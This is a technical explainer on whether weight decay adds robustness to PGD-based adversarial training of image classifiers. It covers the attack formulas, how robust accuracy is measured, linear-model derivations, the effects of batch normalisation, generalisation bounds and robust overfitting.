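# Weight regularisation combined with adversarial training: what it adds against projected gradient descent attacks, and how to tell

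## What are adversarial training, projected gradient descent and weight regularisation?

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, harder to fool. During training, an attack alters each image slightly to cause an error, and the network learns from the altered image. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in many small steps. Weight regularisation is an older technique that keeps the numbers inside the network (its weights) from growing large, most often by penalising the sum of their squares. It is ordinarily used to stop a network from memorising its training data. The penalty is easy to add to adversarial training, but judging whether it adds any resistance to attack is partly a measurement problem, because researchers often use PGD both to train the network and to test it.

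### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph by moving each pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) notes that classifiers get adversarial examples wrong far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

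The limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the attacker may choose any x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. What that allows depends on how one measures distance, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the usual options:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Every pixel may move, each by up to ε.
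- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes.
- L0 is the number of pixels changed, however large each change is.

Budgets in different norms can't be compared directly. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values per image, and the common L∞ budget for it is 8/255, or eight levels on the 0–255 scale. Changing every value by that much gives an L2 distance of √3072 × 8/255, about 1.74. But *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses an L2 budget of 128/255, about 0.50, for the same dataset. All of these norms are approximations of "looks the same to a person", and Carlini and Wagner say explicitly that none of them measures this perfectly.

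### From one gradient step to many

An attacker who holds the network's weights θ can compute how the loss L (the measure of how badly the network predicts the correct label y) responds to each pixel value. This is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues' paper, uses it once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

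FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient because the L∞ budget lets each pixel value change by up to ε, regardless of the others. If the loss were a linear function of the image, the attacker would increase it most by moving every value the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This attack is exact for logistic regression. In a deep network, the gradient describes the loss only near x, but FGSM takes the full step using the gradient at x alone.

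The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{0} = x, \qquad x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\big\}$$

The clip moves any value more than ε from the original to the nearest edge of the allowed range, and keeps every value between 0 and 255. They used a step size of α = 1 on that scale and min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is ten steps for ε = 8.

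PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made standard with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, usually begins from a random point inside the budget:

$$x^{0} = x + u, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\big)$$

Here u is random noise within the budget, and Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. For L∞, the projection is BIM's clip. For L2, it shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε.

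Suppose one pixel has the value 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2. The attack may move it anywhere from 92 to 108. Say the random start puts it at 105.

| Step | Sign of the gradient at this pixel | Value after the step | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 107 | 107 |
| 2 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 3 | − | 106 | 106 |

At step 2 the pixel overshoots its range and the projection returns it to 108. At step 3 the pixel moves down because the sign of its gradient has flipped: the other pixels have also moved, and the loss slopes the other way around the new image. FGSM takes only one step, so with a positive gradient at the start it would have sent the pixel to 108 and stopped. If the sign is positive again at step 4, the pixel goes back to 108. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that when the attack fails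 on an image, the entire perturbation often falls into a similar loop at the edge of the budget. With a fixed step size, the next image depends only on the current one, so once a perturbation recurs it will keep recurring, and the attack can stop early without changing the result.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call BIM and PGD nearly identical apart from the random start, and advise against counting them as separate evidence. The name PGD doesn't always imply a random start. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attacks, lists the random start as an option that can be turned on or off in PGD, and Doldo and colleagues start from the unaltered image but still call the attack PGD. A number after the name is the number of steps, so PGD-7 takes seven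 steps.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues state the aim of adversarial training as one optimisation problem with another inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation finds the perturbation δ within the budget that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation then looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over images and labels. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then makes an ordinary weight update on the altered images. The update changes the network, so the next batch needs fresh attacks. With PGD-7, this adds seven forward and backward passes to every update. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained with FGSM and an objective that gave clean and altered images equal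 weight, whereas Mądry and colleagues train only on altered images.

If the trainer could solve the inner problem exactly, a small enough loss would be a guarantee for the images in question, since no permitted perturbation could produce a higher loss. PGD only approximates the solution, because a deep network's loss has many separate peaks as a function of the image, and an attack that climbs along the gradient reaches one of them without showing whether a higher one exists. The loss PGD finds is therefore a lower bound on the true maximum, and adversarial training pushes down that lower bound.

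Mądry and colleagues gave evidence that the bound is usually good. For each of a handful of test images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist. The experiment is persuasive for the networks they examined, but less so for a network trained with an additional term, because that term may reshape the loss surface the attack climbs. Carlini and colleagues warn that any change to training can affect how well an existing attack performs.

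The number of attack steps matters too. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps per image to make an undefended ImageNet classifier fail at ε = 4/255. Some images take thousands of steps. Running that many during training would take too much computation, so the network learns from an attack with fewer steps than a careful tester would use.

### Adding the weight penalty

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, write the combination as

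$$\min_{w}\Big(\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta, w), y\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2\Big)$$

where f is the network, w its weights (θ above) and λ the strength of the penalty. The factor of one half is a convenience that makes the penalty's gradient exactly λw. Where an author writes λ‖w‖² instead, the same λ penalises twice as hard.

The penalty does not contain δ. For any given weights, then, the attacker faces the same problem with or without it, and its only influence is through the weight update. With learning rate η, and g for the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights, one update under plain gradient descent is

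$$w \leftarrow w - \eta g - \eta\lambda w = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta g$$

Each step shrinks every weight by a small fixed proportion and then adjusts it to fit the altered images. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Ghiasi and colleagues started with η = 0.1 and found that λ = 0.00089 was the best fixed setting. Together, these values multiply each weight by 0.999911 per step. At that rate, a weight with no gradient from the loss would shrink to about 41% of its size after 10,000 steps, so weights stay large only if the gradient updates keep increasing their size.

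This shrinking is why people use "weight decay" and "L2 penalty" as synonyms. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that the two are equivalent under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on small random batches) if the coefficient is converted. A rule that shrinks weights by a fraction d per step matches an L2 coefficient λ equal to d divided by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, shrinking by 0.0001 per step corresponds to λ = 0.001. A published value of λ therefore means little without the learning rate and the update rule.

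The equivalence fails for Adam, a popular optimiser that scales each weight's step by the size of that weight's recent gradients. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the two rules in simplified form. With m̂ for the running average of the gradient, v̂ for the running average of its square and c for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, Adam with an L2 penalty is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m + \lambda w}{\sqrt{\hat v} + c}$$

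and Adam with decoupled weight decay, known as AdamW, is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + c} - \eta\lambda w$$

In the first rule, Adam divides the penalty term by √v̂ along with the rest of the update. Take two weights of equal size, one with √v̂ = 0.01 and the other with √v̂ = 0.1. The L2 penalty shrinks the first about ten times as fast as the second, so the weights with the largest gradients get the least regularisation. AdamW shrinks both at the same rate. In Loshchilov and Hutter's full algorithm, the penalty's gradient also enters both running averages. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that for optimisers that rescale weights unequally, no choice of L2 coefficient reproduces decoupled decay. Their experiments measured test error without attacks. Ghiasi and colleagues trained their main models with SGD, where the distinction matters much less.

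### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly at every point within the perturbation budget, so one misclassified point in the box around an image makes that image a failure. Checking every point is computationally infeasible for networks of realistic size. Random sampling is no substitute because it easily misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion.

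Testers therefore run attacks. A successful attack proves that the classifier fails on that image, but a failed attack does not prove that the classifier is robust there, since a different attack, or the same one with more steps, might have succeeded. Accuracy under attack is thus an upper estimate of robust accuracy, and it falls each time an attack succeeds on another image.

A tester should therefore combine attacks image by image. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives an example with two test images and two attacks, each of which fools the classifier on a different image. The error rate is 50% under each attack, so a reader who took the worse of the two results would conclude that half the images are safe. But an attacker who tries both attacks on each image succeeds every time. Testers can combine random restarts of PGD in the same way, and AutoAttack, a standard ensemble,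 does this with its four attacks.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the target model's own weights and gradients, as all the update rules above do. In a transferred attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on one model, the surrogate, and tries them on another, the target. Transferred attacks are normally weaker, but they do not need the target's gradients, which helps when those gradients are misleading (gradient masking).

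Some papers summarise robustness by the accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. The drop alone does not show how high the clean accuracy was. These are Ghiasi and colleagues' results for their best networks with ordinary, fixed weight decay, under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy drop (by subtraction) |
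|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.31% | 45.19% | 39.12 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 47.87% | 16.73% | 31.14 points |

The Tiny ImageNet network looks like the more robust of the two when judged by accuracy drop, because it had less accuracy to lose, but it labels only about one image in six correctly under attack. A heavy penalty can also shrink the drop on a single dataset by lowering clean accuracy. In the extreme case, a network that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" scores 10% with or without an attack, so its accuracy drop is zero. A weak attack also makes the drop smaller, because an image counts as correctly classified when the attack misses an adversarial example. An accuracy drop is therefore hard to interpret without the clean accuracy and a description of the attack.

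## What does a weight penalty do that adversarial training does not already do?

Nobody can solve the attacker's inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, but the solution for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, is a simple formula. That formula contains a weight penalty, so adversarial training regularises this model's weights even when the trainer adds no penalty.

### A penalty inside the loss

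Logistic regression gives an image x the score w·x + b and predicts the label from the sign of the score. If the labels are y = +1 and y = −1, the product y(w·x + b) is positive whenever the prediction is right. The training loss for one image is

$$\log\big(1+\exp(-y(w\cdot x+b))\big)$$

An attacker with an L∞ budget wants to make y(w·x + b) as small as possible. A change δ adds y(w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …) to it, and each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε. The terms don't interact, so the attacker minimises each one separately by choosing δᵢ = −εy sign(wᵢ), which contributes −ε|wᵢ|. Added up, the attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Training on the worst version of every image means minimising

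$$\log\big(1+\exp(-[\,y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\,])\big)$$

With w = (2, −1, 0.5), x = (1, 0.5, 1), b = 0, y = +1 and ε = 0.25, the score is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The L1 norm of w is 3.5, so the attack lowers the score by 0.25 × 3.5 = 0.875, to 1.125. The altered image is (0.75, 0.75, 0.75), and computing its score directly also gives 1.125. The attacker would need ε = 2/3.5, about 0.571, to reach the boundary.

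Ordinary L1 regularisation adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss outside the logarithm, whereas the penalty from adversarial training sits inside it. The outside penalty always pulls the weights toward zero with strength λ. The inside penalty's strength is ε multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the wrong label under attack, so it weakens as the model becomes more confident. In the example, that probability is 0.245 and the strength is about 0.061. If all the weights were four times as large, the attacked score would be 4.5, the probability 0.011 and the strength only 0.003.

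Goodfellow and colleagues, who derived the inside penalty, saw this fading as an advantage. They called L1 decay more "worst case" than adversarial training because it keeps shrinking the weights after the model has a comfortable margin. They added that L1 decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do even more when there are many classes. An attacker who wants to replace class a with class b can narrow the gap between their scores by at most ε‖wₐ − w_b‖₁, because the same perturbation affects both scores. With wₐ = (2, −1) and w_b = (1, −1), the norm of the difference is 1, but penalising each class separately gives 3 + 2 = 5.

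Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, disputed the first point. They noticed that the earlier formula left the label y out of the perturbation, so as printed it makes one class harder to classify and the other easier. They also argued that the penalty fades only on images the model classifies correctly and confidently under attack, which requires a small ε. In the example above, any ε over 0.571 makes the attacked score negative. The probability of the wrong label is then above one half, and larger weights push it closer to 1.

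The early experiment comparing adversarial training with L1 weight decay provides little evidence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks (whose units output the largest of several linear functions) on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. An L1 penalty on the first layer was too strong even at a coefficient of 0.0025 and left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training set, while smaller coefficients brought no benefit. Galloway and colleagues object that this is one figure from one trial, on a network of unreported depth, and that it is unclear whether the trial also used adversarial training.

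### Shifting the data, rescaling the loss

An L2 penalty shrinks the weights, but shrinking them does not by itself improve robustness. Halving w and b in the example lowers the score from 2 to 1 and the L1 norm from 3.5 to 1.75, so the ε that flips the label is still 0.571 (1/1.75). Every positive multiple of w, with b scaled to match, has the same boundary and the same adversarial examples. Halving does change the loss on the unaltered image, which rises from 0.13 to 0.31.

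Galloway and colleagues built their account of weight decay on this. For a linear classifier, w·x + b equals ‖w‖₂ d(x), where d(x) is the signed Euclidean distance from the image to the boundary. An attacker with an L2 budget moves the image straight towards the boundary by ε, so the adversarial loss is

$$\log\big(1+\exp(-\|w\|_2\,[\,y\,d(x)-\varepsilon\,])\big)$$

Adversarial training shifts every image by ε towards the wrong side of the decision boundary. Weight decay reduces ‖w‖₂, the factor that multiplies each image's distance from the boundary in the loss. This stretches the loss curve horizontally without changing the distances.

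That factor determines which images influence the fit. Each image affects the boundary in proportion to the slope of the loss at its position. Here is that slope for two correctly classified images, one at distance 0.1 from the boundary and one at distance 2.

| Setting | Pull of the near image | Pull of the far image |
|---|---|---|
| Large weights (‖w‖₂ = 10), no attack | 0.27 | 0.000000002 |
| Large weights, adversarial training with ε = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.0000003 |
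| Small weights (‖w‖₂ = 0.1), no attack | 0.50 | 0.45 |

When the weights are large, the position of the decision boundary depends mostly on the images close to it. Adversarial training increases the influence of these images, but images far from the boundary still have almost none. Small weights give near and far images nearly equal influence. When the weights are very small, the loss is almost linear in the score, and the best w under an L2 penalty is proportional to the average of yx over the training set. If the two classes are equally common, this average is proportional to the mean image of one class minus the mean image of the other.

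The penalty therefore moves the boundary indirectly, by changing how much each training image counts. This plausibly helps with pictures of digits because pixels near the border are almost the same in every class, so the difference of means gives them weights near zero. A model fitted tightly to the images nearest the boundary can put small, arbitrary weights on those pixels, and an attacker can then use each one to shift the model's score by ε|wᵢ|.

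Adversarial training also doesn't limit the size of the weights when some boundary classifies every training image correctly under all perturbations within the budget. Multiplying w by an ever larger factor then drives the adversarial loss to zero. An explicit penalty stops that growth, but it may not change the boundary much. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) proves a result for linear models on data of this kind, with an exponential loss and infinitesimally small steps. Under these conditions, adversarial training by gradient descent approaches the boundary of the smallest-L2-norm solution that still classifies every training point robustly. A very weak L2 penalty would therefore lead to much the same boundary as long training without one. Getting a different boundary requires a penalty strong enough to worsen the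 fit to the training data, or a penalty in a different norm.

### Threes and sevens

Both groups tested logistic regression on the MNIST digits 3 and 7, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25. FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation for this model, so the error under FGSM is the true robust error at that ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues reported that a model with no defence had 1.6% error on clean images and 99% under FGSM. Galloway and colleagues set the initial weights to the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7 ("expert initialisation"), then trained with an L2 penalty. Their model had 4% error on clean images and 59% under FGSM. They also trained one model adversarially, and others from random weights with stronger penalties.

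| Training | Clean error | Error under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| No defence (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 penalty with expert initialisation | 4% | 59% |
| L2 penalty from scratch, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 penalty from scratch, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| FGSM adversarial training | about 4% | about 29% |

The 40-point improvement in the second row is real, but the initialisation supplies most of it. The difference of means with no training at all was already 39 points better than the baseline, at a clean error of about 5.2%. That fits the account above, in which heavy decay drives the weights towards the difference of means, and the third row confirms that a strong L2 penalty gets most of the way there from a random start. The L1 penalty does better than the L2 penalty against this attack, as one would expect when the damage is ε‖w‖₁. (The λ values can't be coefficients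 of the formulas as written here. With pixels between 0 and 1, an L1 coefficient above 0.5 would set every weight to zero, so the code presumably scales the penalty down.)

The adversarially trained model beats every other model in the table at the perturbation size it was trained for. It beats the L2 penalty with expert initialisation by 30 points, with about the same clean error. Galloway and colleagues nevertheless considered weight decay the sounder method, because the adversarially trained model had concentrated its weight on a few pixels and an attack that changed only those pixels defeated it. They distrusted an L1 model with λ = 32 for similar reasons, although its FGSM error was only 25%, slightly below that of adversarial training. Their objection is a good reason not to rely on one threat model, but it doesn't change the table's ranking for L∞ perturbations of 0.25.

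They mention in passing that FGSM training converged on the same solution with or without weight decay, and from either initialisation. This matters for combining the two methods because it shows that the L2 penalty used in the 59% result (λ = 0.05) was too weak to have a visible effect once adversarial training was present.

Galloway and colleagues also found that adversarial training failed at ε = 0.5, and attributed this to the model's limited capacity. A simpler explanation is that an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform mid-grey, so no classifier of any size can label both a 3 and a 7 correctly under every perturbation the budget allows. Training with weight decay does not fail in this way, and a very large λ just makes the model underfit. But being able to train the model does not make it robust at ε = 0.5.

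### Networks without normalisation

The rescaling argument carries over to some deep networks. One example is a network of l layers with no biases (the constants that a layer adds to its output) and with ReLU activations, which pass positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Shrinking every layer's weights by a factor of c therefore shrinks the logits by a factor of c to the power l.

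In a four-layer network with c = 0.9, the logits shrink to 0.656 of their former size. If they were 4, 2 and 0, the probability of the first class falls from 0.87 to 0.75. The network still predicts that class, both here and at every perturbed point where it did before. As in the linear case, correctly classified images now contribute more to the loss, so they have more influence on the next updates.

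Adversarial training has a local counterpart to the shift. Galloway and colleagues showed that, to a first approximation, the worst L2 perturbation of size ε lowers p, the probability the network gives to the correct class, by ε times the length of the gradient of p with respect to the image. Training on perturbed images therefore pushes the network to be less sensitive to its input, image by image. Weight decay shrinks all the weights by the same factor, regardless of where the network is sensitive.

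Biases break the exact scaling. To keep the same predictions when all weights shrink by a factor of c, the first layer's biases must shrink by c, the second layer's by c², and so on, which no ordinary decay rule does. Decay also acts alongside the gradient of the loss, so weights that don't help reduce the loss shrink towards zero. Galloway and colleagues saw this in a small four-layer CIFAR-10 network without biases or normalisation. Its first-layer filters were highly textured when trained without decay, but smoother with it, and some went to zero. In such a network the penalty selects features as well as rescaling the loss. This selection may be the more useful effect, since a small perturbation can change fine texture. With decay, the network scored a few points higher against PGD at small perturbation budgets.

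### Batch normalisation

Many image classifiers, including the ResNets common in robustness research, use batch normalisation. It subtracts the mean over the current batch of images from each unit's incoming signal, then divides by the standard deviation. If the unit's weights double, the signal, its mean and its standard deviation also double, so the output stays the same.

van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, drew the consequence. An L2 penalty on such weights can't make the function simpler, because the network can shrink the weights as far as the penalty demands and still compute the same function. The argument holds equally for adversarial training. A function that is the same for every input is the same for perturbed inputs, so the loss under attack doesn't change either, and neither does the relative influence of the images. The stretching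 of the loss curve disappears in these layers.

Decay still affects training, through the step size. Since rescaling w leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient has no component along w, and by Pythagoras every plain gradient step makes w longer. The gradient also shrinks in proportion to 1/‖w‖. Together these mean that one step turns the direction of w, which is all that matters for the function, by an amount proportional to

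$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\|w\|_2^2}$$

van Laarhoven calls this the effective learning rate. Without decay the weights keep growing and the effective rate sinks towards zero. With decay, growth and shrinking balance at a norm proportional to the fourth root of η/λ, which makes the effective rate proportional to √(ηλ). (The paper prints √(η/λ) at this point, but substitution gives √(ηλ), and only this agrees with its finding that the best η is inversely proportional to λ.) Doubling λ therefore does the same to the effective rate as doubling the learning rate.

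Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested this directly in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, weight decay raised the clean accuracy of a 32-layer ResNet from 73.61% to 77.73%. Without decay, the effective learning rate of the first layer fell by a factor of ten within 50 epochs (passes through the training data). They then trained a network without decay, but after each epoch they rescaled the weights of each normalised layer to the norm they had at the same epoch in the network trained with decay. This rescaling can't change any prediction, yet it recovered almost all of the benefit. Applying decay to the final layer, the only one without normalisation, made little difference.

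*Norm matters* (2018) reports the same outcome when a corrected learning rate replaces weight decay. For weight normalisation, a related method that divides each unit's weights by their norm, *Understanding the Disharmony between Weight Normalization Family and Weight Decay* (2019) proves that changing the learning rate at each step can fully reproduce weight decay.

These experiments measured clean accuracy without attacks, so they don't settle how decay affects robust accuracy. In an adversarially trained network with batch normalisation, changing λ also changes the effective learning rate. If robust accuracy rises, the gain may come from the weights changing direction faster late in training, and a better learning-rate schedule might achieve it without any decay. Copying the layer norms from one run to another, as Zhang and colleagues did, would serve as a control, separating this effect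 from any other effect of decay. The final layer is an exception, since decay there still shrinks the logits.

The effect of weight decay also depends on the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues found that with K-FAC, an optimiser that uses an estimate of the loss's curvature, weight decay reduced the size of the network's input-output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. This is close to what a defender wants, because small changes to the image then change the logits less. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe another case. With Muon, an optimiser that gives each layer's update a fixed maximum strength, weight decay implicitly limits each weight matrix to stretching its input by a factor of at most 1/λ, where λ is the decay coefficient. At λ = 0.1, the value that *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) used for language models, every layer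 can still stretch its input tenfold, so the limit gives little protection.

Apte attributes the benefit of weight decay in language models mainly to more stable training, since these models are trained on far more data than they have weights and are unlikely to overfit. Overfitting is more likely in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where even the four-layer network of Galloway and colleagues had about three times as many weights as the dataset has images.

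### What norm-based bounds predict

In theory, the penalty's clearest role is to reduce overfitting. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a ResNet trained against PGD on CIFAR-10 whose accuracy under attack was about 96% on training images and 47% on test images. The corresponding difference in loss, called the robust generalisation gap, is the average worst-case loss on new images minus the average on training images. Several groups have proved upper bounds on this gap that grow with the size of the weights.

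The bounds use Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the best function in a class can match random signs assigned to the training images, averaged over many assignments. A class that matches random signs well can memorise the training data. With high probability, the gap between training loss and expected test loss is at most twice this complexity plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. Adversarial Rademacher complexity is the same quantity computed for the worst-case loss.

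For linear classifiers under an L∞ attack, the attack adds a term of at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt{n}}\times\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \|w\|_1\le W\\ \sqrt{d} & \text{if } \|w\|_2\le W\end{cases}$$

where n is the number of training images and d the number of values per image. The √d comes from the derivation at the start of this section. The attacker gains ε‖w‖₁, and a weight vector with L2 norm W can have an L1 norm as large as W√d. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. Yin and colleagues proved a matching lower bound on the complexity, so the dependence on dimension is not a weakness of the proof, and they suggested constraining the L1 norm instead of the L2 norm. In their experiments L1 regularisation could reduce the adversarial generalisation error.

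The norm W differs between the L1 and L2 constraints. If all d weights equal 1, the L1 norm is d and the L2 norm is √d, and the added term is the same size under both constraints. If a single weight equals 1 and the rest are zero, both norms are 1, and the added term is √d times as large under the L2 constraint. Weights like these, with only a few non-zero entries, are called sparse. Tsilivis and colleagues worked out what this difference implies for L∞ attacks when a linear rule generates the labels.

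| True weights | Images | Penalty with the better bound |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | L2 slightly better without attack, about equal at larger ε |
| Sparse | Dense | L1, at every ε |
| Dense | Sparse | L2, also under attack |
| Sparse | Sparse | About equal without attack, L1 increasingly better as ε grows |

These comparisons are between upper bounds, so they could rank the penalties wrongly. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, avoided that problem by deriving exact results for binary classification in the limit of high dimension. They confirmed that when data are scarce, the choice of norm matters more as the perturbations grow. At least for linear models, then, L2 is not the natural penalty to combine with L∞ adversarial training, and it is popular more because it is convenient than because it suits this kind of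 training.

For deep networks, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, proved the first bound that applies to the adversarial loss itself. Earlier attempts had covered at most two layers or had replaced the loss with an easier one. The difficulty was that the worst perturbation depends on all the layers together, whereas the usual proofs treat one layer at a time on fixed inputs. For a fully connected network with l layers and width h, the complexity is at most of order

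$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{l\log l}\;\prod_{j=1}^{l} M_j}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where B limits the size of the inputs and Mⱼ limits the Frobenius norm of layer j, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. An L2 penalty pushes down exactly these norms, so the bound predicts a smaller gap with more decay. Xiao and colleagues also found that weight norm and the gap rise together in trained networks, though that correlation alone would not show that shrinking the weights closes the gap.

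Reducing this bound does not necessarily improve measured robustness. In the earlier example of a four-layer ReLU network, multiplying every layer's weights by 0.9 reduces the product of the norms, and therefore the bound, to 0.656 of its old value, but changes no predictions, with or without an attack. This is because the bound applies to the loss, which depends on the scale of the logits, while robust accuracy does not. The connection is even weaker in a network with batch normalisation, because the norms of the normalised layers can take any value without affecting the function the network computes.

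The bound is also far too large to predict accuracy. The width h counts the input layer, so it is at least 3,072 for CIFAR-10. With h at that minimum, four layers, 50,000 training images, and B + ε and every Mⱼ equal to 1, the expression comes to about 32, before an unstated constant. The theorem assumes a bounded loss, and if that loss lies between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed 1. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that Rademacher complexity and other traditional tools have produced bounds for deep networks that are too loose to be informative.

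The gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images can shrink because test accuracy rises or because training accuracy falls. Xiao and colleagues put more recent adversarially trained networks at roughly 80% robust accuracy on training images and 60% on test images, a smaller gap and a higher test accuracy than earlier networks had. A weight penalty heavy enough to leave a network at 40% on training images and 38% on test images would narrow the gap much further, but the network would be less robust on test images.

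## How much does weight decay add to adversarial training in practice?

How much weight decay adds depends on the baseline. Experimenters can compare weight decay with no penalty, compare a tuned penalty with the usual one, or test whether a penalty still helps with early stopping. The first comparison is the simplest but also the hardest to find, because the baseline network usually has some decay already.

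### Decay against no decay

Galloway and colleagues made this comparison with their four-layer CIFAR-10 network. They trained it with the Adam optimiser for 250 epochs, the first 50 on unaltered images, so that it would be good enough to generate useful attacks, and the other 200 on PGD-7 examples with a step of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. One copy had no weight penalty and the other had an L2 penalty with λ = 0.001. The description of the procedure indicates that both copies had adversarial training, although the paper's title, *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, might suggest that only one did. Galloway and colleagues also attribute the textured filters in the copy without decay to PGD training.

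Under 20-step PGD, the copy trained with weight decay was usually 3 to 6 points more accurate than the copy without it at perturbation budgets below 16/255. The largest difference was 6.8 points, at 5/255. Above 16/255 the copy without decay was more accurate, but this matters little because accuracy had already fallen to about 15%, and random guessing gives 10%.

At perturbation budgets below 16/255, both networks lost accuracy at about the same rate as the budget grew, but the network without weight decay was less accurate throughout. Weight decay seems to have made the network a better classifier in general, and that advantage persisted under attack. This is a real gain in accuracy under PGD, but it would hardly show in the drop from clean to attacked accuracy.

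This result comes from one pair of small networks, and the conditions favoured weight decay. Galloway and colleagues used no random crops, flips or other data augmentation apart from the attacks, which left more overfitting for the penalty to prevent. The networks also had no batch normalisation, so the penalty could do more than change the step size.

An experiment by Ghiasi and colleagues on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, suggests the opposite. They searched for the fixed λ that gave the best robust accuracy on held-out images and found 0.0000005. At their learning rate, a penalty that weak shrinks a weight that receives no other updates by only a few per cent over all of training, so it is effectively no decay. Whether a fixed penalty beats none therefore seems to depend on the dataset and the network.

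### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Adversarial training can make a network less robust if it goes on too long. Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with broader layers, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against 10-step PGD at 8/255, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Error on attacked test images reached its low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

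They named this robust overfitting. Clean error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so someone watching only clean accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. In robust overfitting, the network gets worse on test images against the same attack it trained on, whereas in catastrophic overfitting it learns to resist a weak training attack but fails against a stronger one.

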